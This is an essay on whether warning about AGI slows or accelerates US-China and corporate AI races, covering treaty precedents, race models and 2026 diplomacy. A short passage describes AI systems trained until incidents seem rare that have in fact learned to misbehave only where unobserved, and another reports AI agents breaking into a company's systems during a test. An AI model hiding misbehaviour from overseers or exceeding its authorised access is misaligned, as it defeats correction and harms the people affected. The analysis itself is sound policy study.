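Leaders' awareness of the danger did not produce an agreement in 1946, and the 1972 agreement was reached without mass public pressure. Leaders in all five cases believed that the technology was real, so the cases can't show whether an agreement is possible without that belief. Fear of harm at home was strong in the negotiations over fallout and ozone, but Nixon needed little of it to give up germ weapons. Leaders seem to need more conviction when an agreement requires them to give up more.

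*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The signatories of the 1963 test ban could still test nuclear weapons underground, Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he agreed to ban biological ones, and refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. If nothing can substitute for AGI, leaders would need more conviction to restrict it than any of these agreements required.

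Five famous cases are also a poor sample. Four of them ended in a signed agreement, though far more proposals were never negotiated. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, criticise scholars for generally neglecting failed attempts to have a danger treated as a security threat. The cases are not independent either, since the same two superpowers were central to most of them. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch episode is a single observation and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. People can also choose whichever precedent suits them. RAND, an American research institute, notes that people already use analogies for AI to justify particular models of governance.

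AI differs from these technologies in ways that mostly make agreement harder. Inspectors can count chips as they count missiles, but the same chips could be used to design a drug or train a forbidden model. Better algorithms may also let developers do more with fewer chips, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the most advanced systems may still need large, visible data centres. According to the Oxford analysis, the verification problem may have no technical solution. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling. But they think today's great powers know more about each other than the superpowers did in 1946 and have less directly opposed interests.

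Timing also makes agreement harder. The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that uncertainty and unequal capabilities prevent strong agreements while a technology is new, and that by the time these obstacles shrink, societies depend on the technology. The article on nuclear lock-in makes the same argument about the bomb, since leaders did not agree on the danger until they had built their defences around nuclear weapons. This is a decent argument for informing leaders about AGI early, though the Soviet reaction to Hiroshima shows how doing so could go wrong.

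### The argument from self-interest

*Against racing to AGI* argues that a state that understood the risks would want to cooperate even if it cared only about itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the usual case for racing, in which AGI gives its owner the power to dominate everyone else. They score each outcome for one of two rival states and then revise the scores:

| Outcome | Score in the case for racing | Score after their revisions |
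|---|---|---|
| Both states refrain | 3 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

The original scores form a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0). The revisions lower the score for a mutual race because haste makes nuclear war and losing control of AI more likely. Racing alone also scores less, because the rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the leader gained a decisive advantage. Mutual restraint scores more because the two states could work together on safety and would be less likely to fight. The result is a stag hunt, in which each side does best if both cooperate but is better off racing if it expects the other to race.

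Without the bonus for cooperation, mutual restraint would score 3, and racing would be better than refraining if the rival raced and no worse if it didn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the bonus partly by saying that states can verify and enforce an agreement, but the Oxford analysis doubts that they can.

A leader could also accept every revised score and still race out of distrust. With these numbers, refraining has the higher expected score only if the leader sees more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will refrain. The paper presents only the order of the scores as meaningful, but this threshold depends heavily on their size. If letting the rival race alone scored −10 instead of 0, the leader would need to be about 85% confident that the rival would refrain.

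Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's choice isn't fixed. In 2025 they saw little evidence that governments were already racing to AGI, and they argued that starting a race would convince the other side that it had to join. They do not say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they note that extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. A leader who was certain the rival would race might still refrain if they thought a second reckless project would add substantially to the chance of extinction. Most leaders probably won't be that sure, and they would want evidence about the rival's data centres as well as a briefing on the danger of AGI.

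## How attention to AGI speeds up companies and states

A warning about AGI can make listeners more eager to build it, because they have to accept that AI is powerful before they will care about its danger, and the power is easier to grasp. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky imagines a friend who accepts that AI could soon be extremely powerful, misses the rest of the message, and sets out to make sure the right people build it first. He writes that he has seen something like this in several significant cases, but he gives no examples.

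*How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky, 2021) had already described how the caution and competition frames lead people to favor different actions. People who take the caution frame fear that AI systems with their own goals might push humanity aside, or that countries might fight over technology they had no time to plan for. They want more trust between the great powers and less money going into AI. People who take the competition frame expect the first government or company with powerful AI to make many of the decisions that follow, so they want to speed up whichever one they trust.

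Karnofsky takes both frames seriously, and they can overlap. A person who fears haste might want one careful country to get far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. The choice between the frames depends largely on how hard it is to make an AI do what its builders intend. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that this problem would drastically worsen the future below 5%, which would give them little reason to slow down, and others put it above 95%.

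Still, he expects competition to attract more support than it deserves. He argues in *How to make the best of the most important century?* that people get more excited about good guys beating bad guys than about avoiding a disaster nobody intended, and that they are usually too sure who the good guys are. People can also make money by speeding up a company they favour. And a hostile country is easier to fear than a machine with the wrong goals, because the machine sounds like science fiction.

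Karnofsky singles out national security officials because his impression is that government culture is preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and fairly uninterested in dangers that all countries share, such as pandemics. The evidence on ordinary citizens points towards caution instead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a cross-country survey in which respondents who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. This correlation doesn't show how anyone would respond to a warning, and the respondents don't run AI programmes.

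A warning can also fail years later. Karnofsky imagines that after a series of alarming incidents, companies train their systems until such incidents become rare, and most people conclude that the problem is solved. But the systems may only have learned to misbehave where nobody would notice. People who understood the original worry would suspect this, but those who had heard only that AI was "dangerous" might now support developing it at full speed.

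### Four ways a convinced listener adds speed

A listener who comes away seeing AGI as a competition can do different kinds of damage by starting a new AI project, giving an existing one more money, cutting precautions, or opposing regulation on the grounds that it won't bind rivals.

A new AGI project adds a developer whose precautions nobody else controls. In an online argument about AI campaigning, one participant claimed that early warnings about AI contributed directly to the founding and first funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, warnings can help create new developers by influencing only a handful of people. The effect of a message on racing may therefore depend less on the average listener than on the most ambitious one, whom opinion polls don't identify.

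Larger budgets bring AGI closer and leave less time for safety research, although they also let companies pay for more of that research. Government funding for a national programme would have the same two effects as private investment, and might also create a new competitor.

A developer can cut precautions without new money. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would divert time and resources from safety research, and officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risk officials accept.

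The American atomic bomb project shows that a rival can speed up a country's work without being close to success. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think the Americans put development ahead of safety partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

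### Invoking a rival to defeat a rule

Opposing regulation differs from the other three because it removes constraints from every developer in the country, including any willing to go slowly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the reasoning behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, each month gained adds more to national security than oversight could, so a country should win first and regulate afterwards.

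Abiri finds the argument throughout American politics. Ted Cruz said when announcing a Senate hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. That March, OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on the most advanced models. Both companies had an obvious commercial interest in having fewer state laws, whatever they believed about China.

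That interest makes it hard to attribute the argument to awareness of AGI. Abiri also cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, in which he warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Technology companies would probably have invoked China against AI rules even if nobody had mentioned AGI. But the argument is more persuasive to a legislator who believes in AGI, because losing to China in a technology that might decide the balance of power is much more frightening than losing in social networks.

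The same person can warn about AI and argue against pausing it. Abiri notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress to expect grave AI threats to national security within two to three years, and also argued that an American pause would give power to adversaries. People who make this argument about competition don't always stick to it. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

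The Chinese government seems to make a milder version of the sacrifice. Its final generative AI rules, issued in July 2023, dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept content controls and security assessments. Abiri admits that outsiders have to infer Beijing's reasons from public statements. If each government does point to the other's leniency, both could end up with weaker rules than either would have chosen alone, even if neither starts a crash programme.

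Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows development enough to matter, and being first adds more security than lightly regulated AI takes away. He disputes all three. On the first, he points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though American private investment in AI was nearly twelve times China's in 2024.

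These figures are decent evidence that leads in chatbots were short-lived at the time. They are weaker evidence about AGI, since someone who expects AI to start improving itself could argue that a lead of a few months would be enough. A hawkish legislator could conclude from such a narrow lead that the country can't risk any regulation.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race affects precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless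 of the losers' precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

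Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. One team has a capability of 1.4 and the other 1.0. How careful they are depends on what they know:

- **No information.** Neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Starting from complete safety, a small cut raises a team's chance of winning by half the size of the cut. But each team wins half the time, so the cut adds just as much to its chance of causing a disaster. Neither gains by cutting, so both choose complete safety. The stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0, with no risk. (With n teams, the formula is s = µ/(en), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.)
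- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. The formula is s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, which here is half the team's capability. The stronger team chooses 0.7 and the weaker one 0.5. The stronger team wins by 0.7 to 0.5, with a 30% chance of disaster.
- **Public information.** Both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team would drop every precaution if that let it win, because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. This would give it a score of 1.0. The stronger team can keep ahead only by lowering its own safety level to 0.4, the gap between their capabilities, so the chance of disaster is 60%. (In general, the winner's safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by e, up to 1.)

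If enmity were 0.5, the weaker team would benefit somewhat from its rival's success and would be less willing to take risks. With public information, the stronger team could then choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

The table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ still at 2.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
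|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With five teams and no information, each team expects to win only a fifth of the time. Its carelessness is then less likely to cause the disaster, but cutting precautions improves its chances of winning as much as it would with fewer teams. With public information, extra teams make it more likely that the runner-up is close behind the leader. But when information is private and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

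More information can also make a race safer. If the two teams had capabilities of 1.8 and 0.5, a leader that could see how far ahead it was would take full precautions. Without that knowledge, it would choose a safety level of 0.9. Publishing capabilities therefore makes lopsided races safer but close races more dangerous, and in the table the added danger outweighs the added safety.

### What the model's warning depends on

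"Information" in this model means knowledge of the teams' capabilities, not awareness of AGI. The model assumes every team already knows how valuable the prize is and how likely its own shortcuts are to cause a disaster. A team that didn't believe its shortcuts could cause a disaster would set its safety level to 0, because precautions would only slow it down. The model therefore gives reason both to tell existing competitors about the danger and to avoid attracting new ones. Describing the race as a struggle between enemies could also do harm by raising enmity.

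The result about information depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting a weaker competitor sometimes win. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. A competitor that learns it is well behind tends to compete less, and in an uncertain race a close rival gains less from dropping each precaution. They expect races to be highly decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Much recent progress in AI looks like that, so the more pessimistic result might still apply.

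Armstrong and his co-authors also have each team choose its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while watching each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, which are all they care about. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, but the firms can keep pace with safety research without any government making them. In between, both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

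In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm is more tempted to cheat if it can hide its progress until it releases a product and so build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The teams in the 2013 model can't punish cheating, so they have no use for information that would reveal it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

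The firms in the model know the true risk, but real executives rely on estimates. If executives think the risk is low, persuading them that it is high could be enough to make them slow down, without appealing to their conscience. A milder warning might leave them in the range where both racing and restraint are possible. To slow down, they would then also need a reason to expect their rival to do the same.

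### The dispute over campaigning for a pause

One supporter of pausing AI, writing online after the release of ChatGPT, worried that campaigns for a pause could do more harm than good. The writer argued that when Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky first warned about advanced AI, many people decided that nobody should build it, but a few decided that they should build it themselves, and those few started today's race. The writer did not think the early warnings were a mistake, because they also created the field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend.

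The writer worried more about politicians, because they tend to see issues as conflicts between sides and have read little of the relevant research, and because most governments have more power to make things worse than better. Some governments might refuse to build AGI while others try to get it first. The writer thought there was about an even chance that campaigning for a pause was good on balance.

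Several people replied that the idea of powerful AI was already mainstream. One thought that government projects might slow the race by dividing researchers and chips among more developers. This conflicts with the 2013 model's finding that extra teams usually add danger, but the model leaves out how long the race takes, so it can't settle whether such projects would slow it. The reply also assumes that the supply of researchers and chips is fairly fixed, but a government with a large budget could pay for more of both. Another participant expected the campaigning itself to change little, but feared that a pause law might speed up AI overall.

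The writer answered that attention is a matter of degree, and governments could still give AI much more attention than they did. A treaty would probably gain only a few years, so even modest extra racing could cancel out the benefit.

Another reply was about what campaigners should tell politicians. A technology can have the power to do good, to deter an attack, or to do indiscriminate harm. Nuclear weapons can deter other countries from using theirs, but an engineered pandemic virus would do almost nothing except harm, including to its makers' own country. The commenter thought superintelligence might be more like the virus, and that politicians who saw it that way would have less reason to want it. Unlike a claim about AI's power, this argument gives builders a reason to stop, as does Karnofsky's message that AI could harm its own builders.

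The comparison with viruses is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme anyway. AGI also offers the prospect of medicines and economic growth, unlike a pandemic virus. And a builder can accept the warning about loss of control but think it applies only to careless rivals, and so try to build AGI first. To dissuade that builder, a campaigner would have to argue that even careful developers could lose control, or that the race would force them to be less careful, as it does the stronger team in the 2013 model.

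## How American and Chinese policymakers react to each other's interest in AGI

Governments can also believe that only their rivals would be careless with AGI. Suppose a US senator who wants more money for American research argues in a hearing that the first country to build AGI will dominate all the others. An analyst in Beijing reads the transcript and reports that the United States intends to dominate China, so the Chinese government pays for more AI chips. American officials then cite the spending as proof that China was racing all along, and the senator gets her funding, even if neither country was racing when she spoke.

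American and Chinese policymakers react most strongly to each other's interest in AGI when they expect AGI to settle the balance of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over most AI research at some point, after which the leading country would pull further ahead every month and could eventually disarm everyone else easily. A government that believes this can't wait for proof that its rival is racing, because by then it might be too late to catch up. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control the AI it builds. A government that doesn't assume this has a reason to slow down if it expects the same rapid progress.

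### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two explanations of why rivals arm. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, and each builds weapons in case the other attacks. Each knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes the other knows it too, so it sees aggression as the only explanation when the other builds more. People often describe the years before 1914 this way. The remedy is reassurance, such as one side visibly holding back.

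In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and will go as far as others let it. It sees restraint as weakness, as Hitler did in 1938, and only firmness stops it. The right policy under one model can therefore be disastrous under the other.

An arms build-up fits both models, so telling them apart requires other evidence. One clue is whether a country's programme began before its rival did anything alarming. Another is how the country responds when its rival holds back, since a frightened state should ease off and an expansionist one should take advantage. The best evidence is what leaders tell each other in private, which historians usually see only decades later.

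The United States ran something like the second test in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let the chip maker Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence. Few orders came, which the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed in November 2026 to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On the spiral model, China had learned from earlier American controls not to depend on American suppliers, and one concession was too little to change that. On the deterrence model, China ignored the concession and kept working to escape American leverage. The episode fits both models, but it is some evidence against a Chinese crash programme for AGI, since China would presumably buy every good chip it could get if it were running one. The sales also weren't purely an act of restraint, because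 the US government was to take a quarter of the revenue.

AGI also differs from the weapons Jervis had in mind because its developers could lose control of it. If China really is expansionist, the deterrence model implies that the United States should stay ahead, but a faster American programme would still raise the risk of losing control. The model therefore supports keeping chips from China more clearly than it supports building AGI sooner.

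### From AlphaGo to the American action plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that the match had made a deep impression on politicians. Their account is decent evidence that AlphaGo got officials' attention. It's only plausible that AlphaGo caused the plan, because Chinese ministries were already working on AI policy and the White House had published its own AI strategy in October 2016.

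The American reaction to the plan is better documented. Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and its final report in 2021 cited China's ambition to take the lead within a decade as a reason for the United States to spend far more. This establishes the link, but the plan and the report were about AI in general, and neither government had announced a race to AGI.

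In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. In May 2024 China created a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. The controls plausibly made the fund larger, but it was the third such fund and the first dated from 2014, so China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls.

The exchange turned to AGI in June 2024 with Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of a few months could be decisive. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he describes how formidable China would be "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised. He did not claim that China was already racing. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Once China could see that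 it would lose, the United States would offer to leave the Chinese government alone and share the benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on the technology.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises several objections to this plan. China might attack before the United States had won. An American government with a monopoly on superintelligence might become a dictatorship itself, or might not care enough about safety to use its lead to make AI safer. The plan is also hard to present to Chinese officials as reassurance, because the offer would come only after China had lost the ability to refuse it.

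Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner may plausibly have influenced the recommendation, given the timing and the similar argument. But the Commission had favoured tougher competition with China for years and might have reached the idea without him. In November 2025 Trump ordered a programme called the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission applies AI to scientific research, so it is weak evidence that the government adopted the Commission's goal.

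The claim that DeepSeek caused the White House's AI plan is unsupported, though it looks like the clearest case of a Chinese advance provoking an American response. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the model came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which promised to remove regulatory barriers in order to win. But Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before the crash.

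DeepSeek could still have shaped what the plan contains. The plan encourages American companies to do as DeepSeek does and release open models, which anyone can download. It also calls for federal evaluators to check Chinese models for censorship. Even so, the race it describes is for dominance in AI generally, including chips, data centres and exports.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that these American texts influenced decisions in Beijing. Chinese officials may well have read Aschenbrenner and the Commission, but there is little public evidence that either changed what China did. Three days after the White House published its action plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. He was speaking at an annual conference whose date the organisers had set well in advance, so the timing doesn't show that he was replying to the plan. Xi Jinping told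 the same conference in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He didn't name the United States, and he offered to help developing countries build up their own AI.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has worked with Chinese colleagues on AI governance, concludes in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the account of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputes this account of China's aims, but he finds it plausible that AI could reach a stage at which the leader keeps its advantage indefinitely.

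The October 2026 paper *Triple Risk* largely agrees with him. It points out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China's public statements and actions do not suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. American technology companies do much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat, and they benefit if officials believe in it. The sale of H200 chips suggests that the US government has not raced consistently either. Two of the paper's three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

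Chinese policy offers some support for this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people use AI, reaching 90% for some applications by 2030. A government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years would probably care less about getting AI into factories and clinics.

Other evidence suggests Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. It called for attention to the risks in the same sentence. *China's Cognitive AI Research* (William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, 2023) examined Chinese scientific papers and concluded that China was working towards AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's primary objective.

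Other analysts put more weight on the rivalry. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, expects AI to be at the forefront of the fiercest contest in history between a rising and a ruling power, and thinks the United States can win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by the American state broadcaster VOA that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up.

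These people disagree less than they seem to. Some Chinese companies and scientists clearly want to build AGI, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to get it before the United States. Such a programme could be secret, though the data centres it needed would probably be hard to hide.

If China isn't racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start, as the *Triple Risk* paper warns. The Trump administration has made that talk harder to interpret by renaming AI "super intelligence", or "SI", a term it uses for ordinary chips and servers as well as for future systems. An analyst in Beijing who counted mentions of superintelligence in American documents would find a sharp increase in autumn 2026, even if American aims had not changed.

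### Talks and chip controls in 2026

Each government's caution can also encourage the other's. If officials in one capital describe AI as a danger to everybody, officials in the other might take this as a sign that they are willing to talk. A small agreement then makes a larger one easier to propose. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it had nothing to gain from a Soviet accident. *Triple Risk* suggests that countries should share methods for controlling AI for the same reason.

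The two governments had begun discussing AI risks before 2026. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, both sent officials to AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. But the strongest agreement was on subjects such as making AI systems transparent to users, which governments can support without agreeing to slow AI development.

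In July 2026 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. In September Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led talks that *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, describes as the first AI dialogue between the two sides. Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, and their governments agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to hold further talks by November, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

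The incident channel still lacked most of its rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. McGuire suspected that September's modest results were already close to the most the relationship could support.

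Competition continued alongside the talks. In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

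Six days later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to restrict Chinese companies from renting time on the best American chips, which they could not buy, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek reported training the model behind R1 on nearly three times as many chips (2,048) of similar computing power.

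The rule also requires a data centre to get permission if it starts renting existing chips to Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), to the United Arab Emirates.

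BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury, which led the AI talks with China, was therefore also behind the new restrictions. But the rule is weak evidence that fear of a Chinese AGI programme drove American policy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) instead places it in the context of concern about chips reaching China illegally and the prospect of tougher oversight from Congress.

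China's commerce ministry responded the next day by accusing the United States of departing from what the two leaders had agreed and threatening countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Chen Hong, a Shanghai academic, attributed the rule to domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). If Chinese officials share his view, they are less likely to see each new restriction as a step in a plan to win AGI. Global Times is state-run, however, so what it prints may differ from what officials believe.

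### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Earlier that day, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

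Xi gives up little by taking this position, though it seems to reverse the roles in the American story of a reckless China. A country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader, so China would ask for them whether it was ambitious or frightened. Trump has the opposite incentive. His objection was also narrower than it sounded. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He seems willing to make a deal with China but not to accept rules that bind everyone.

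On 20 November Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he said the United States "must stay ahead" and blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack, though OpenAI's agents had caused the most prominent break-in of the year. Trump told reporters that day that "whoever wins SI wins". Chinese officials who followed the American coverage would have heard within a few hours that the two countries had agreed on a limit and that American leaders saw AI as a race to win.

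The military understanding might matter, because both militaries would have to give something up to follow a strict version of it. China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, according to an analyst in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. But no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

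The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence of each government's motives than its leader's speeches. A government that reported an accident at one of its own AI companies would embarrass itself and might reveal how advanced its systems are. An expansionist state would have little reason to do that, but a frightened one might if it thought its rival would do the same.

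## How each side estimates the net effect

The adviser in the science ministry has to decide whether to brief the minister decades before archives could show what Washington and Beijing thought of each other's plans. That means guessing how much risk the briefing would remove and how much it would add. Most people with a published opinion on AGI awareness have made this comparison in their heads, and writing it out makes it easier to see where they disagree.

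### A simple accounting

Attention to AGI lowers the chance of a catastrophe if

g × r > m × v + k

where:

- g is the added chance, because of the attention, that an effective rule arrives in time
- r is the risk that the rule removes, in percentage points
- m is the number of months of development time lost because AGI arrives sooner
- v is the risk that each lost month adds, in percentage points
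- k is the risk that developers add by dropping precautions, in percentage points

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of an effective rule by five percentage points, and the rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. The campaign then removes 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 point of risk. But it also attracts investment that brings AGI three months closer, and each month adds 0.2 points of risk. Some developers respond to the extra competition by testing less, which adds another 0.3 points. The campaign therefore adds 3 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9 points and lowers risk by 0.1 points overall. If it brings AGI six months closer instead, it adds 1.5 points and raises risk by 0.5 points overall.

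Small changes to any one input would also reverse the result:

| Input | Value in the example | Attention does net harm if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| g | 5% | below 4.5% |
| r | 20 points | below 18 points |
| m | 3 months | above 3.5 months |
| v | 0.2 points | above 0.23 points |
| k | 0.3 points | above 0.4 points |

The example is deliberately close to balanced, so every input looks decisive. In practice, the sign depends on the inputs people know least about, which are probably g and m. One person might think a campaign raises the chance of an effective rule by 0.5%, and another by 10%. With the other numbers unchanged, the first would expect it to remove 0.1 points of risk and the second 2.0. Reasonable guesses for m could range from zero to a year, which would put the added risk between 0.3 and 2.7 points.

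Two people can disagree greatly about the chance of extinction and still agree about whether publicity helps. Someone who thinks AI is half as dangerous as the example assumes would halve r, v and k. That halves both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't change the sign of the net effect.

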